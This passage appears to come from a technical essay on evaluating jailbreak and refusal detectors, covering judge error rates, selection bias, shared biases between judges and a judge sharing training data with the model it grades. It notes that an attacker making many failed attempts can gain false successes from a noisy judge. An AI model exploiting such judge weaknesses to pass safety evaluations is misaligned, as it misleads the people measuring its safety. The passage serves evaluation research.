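Detectors should be compared on the same stored responses, but the selected heads' effects should be estimated on new prompts, because picking the best of 1,024 heads can amplify errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how selection does this. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, an attacker who makes 100 failed attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success.

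Gao recommends publishing a judge's precision and recall on human-labelled responses, and testing whether superficial changes to a response alter the judge's verdict. Gao tests this by adding a refusing sentence to complete answers, and the same test would work on a cheap detector.

### Errors that the test cannot detect

A strong judge is a useful reference only if it does not share the cheap detector's bias. Suppose both count answers with disclaimers as refusals. After A is ablated, both would report 0.62 instead of 0.30. Their rankings could overlap perfectly, and the correction formula would change nothing, because the phrase list would have *s* = 1 and *f* = 0 when measured against this judge.

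A judge can also share a developer or training data with the model it grades. Young notes that WildGuard's developer also makes the OLMo models, and that the training data for both OLMo releases in the study includes about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's dataset. In the main OLMo comparison, a second classifier from another company found a similar difference between the releases, 32.3 points instead of 36.9. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out mistakes that both classifiers make.

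Human labels can reveal some of these mistakes, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that human annotators can defer to apparent authority or overlook misinformation, and that judges trained on their labels inherit these biases. Testing also can't settle whether an evasive answer should count as a refusal.
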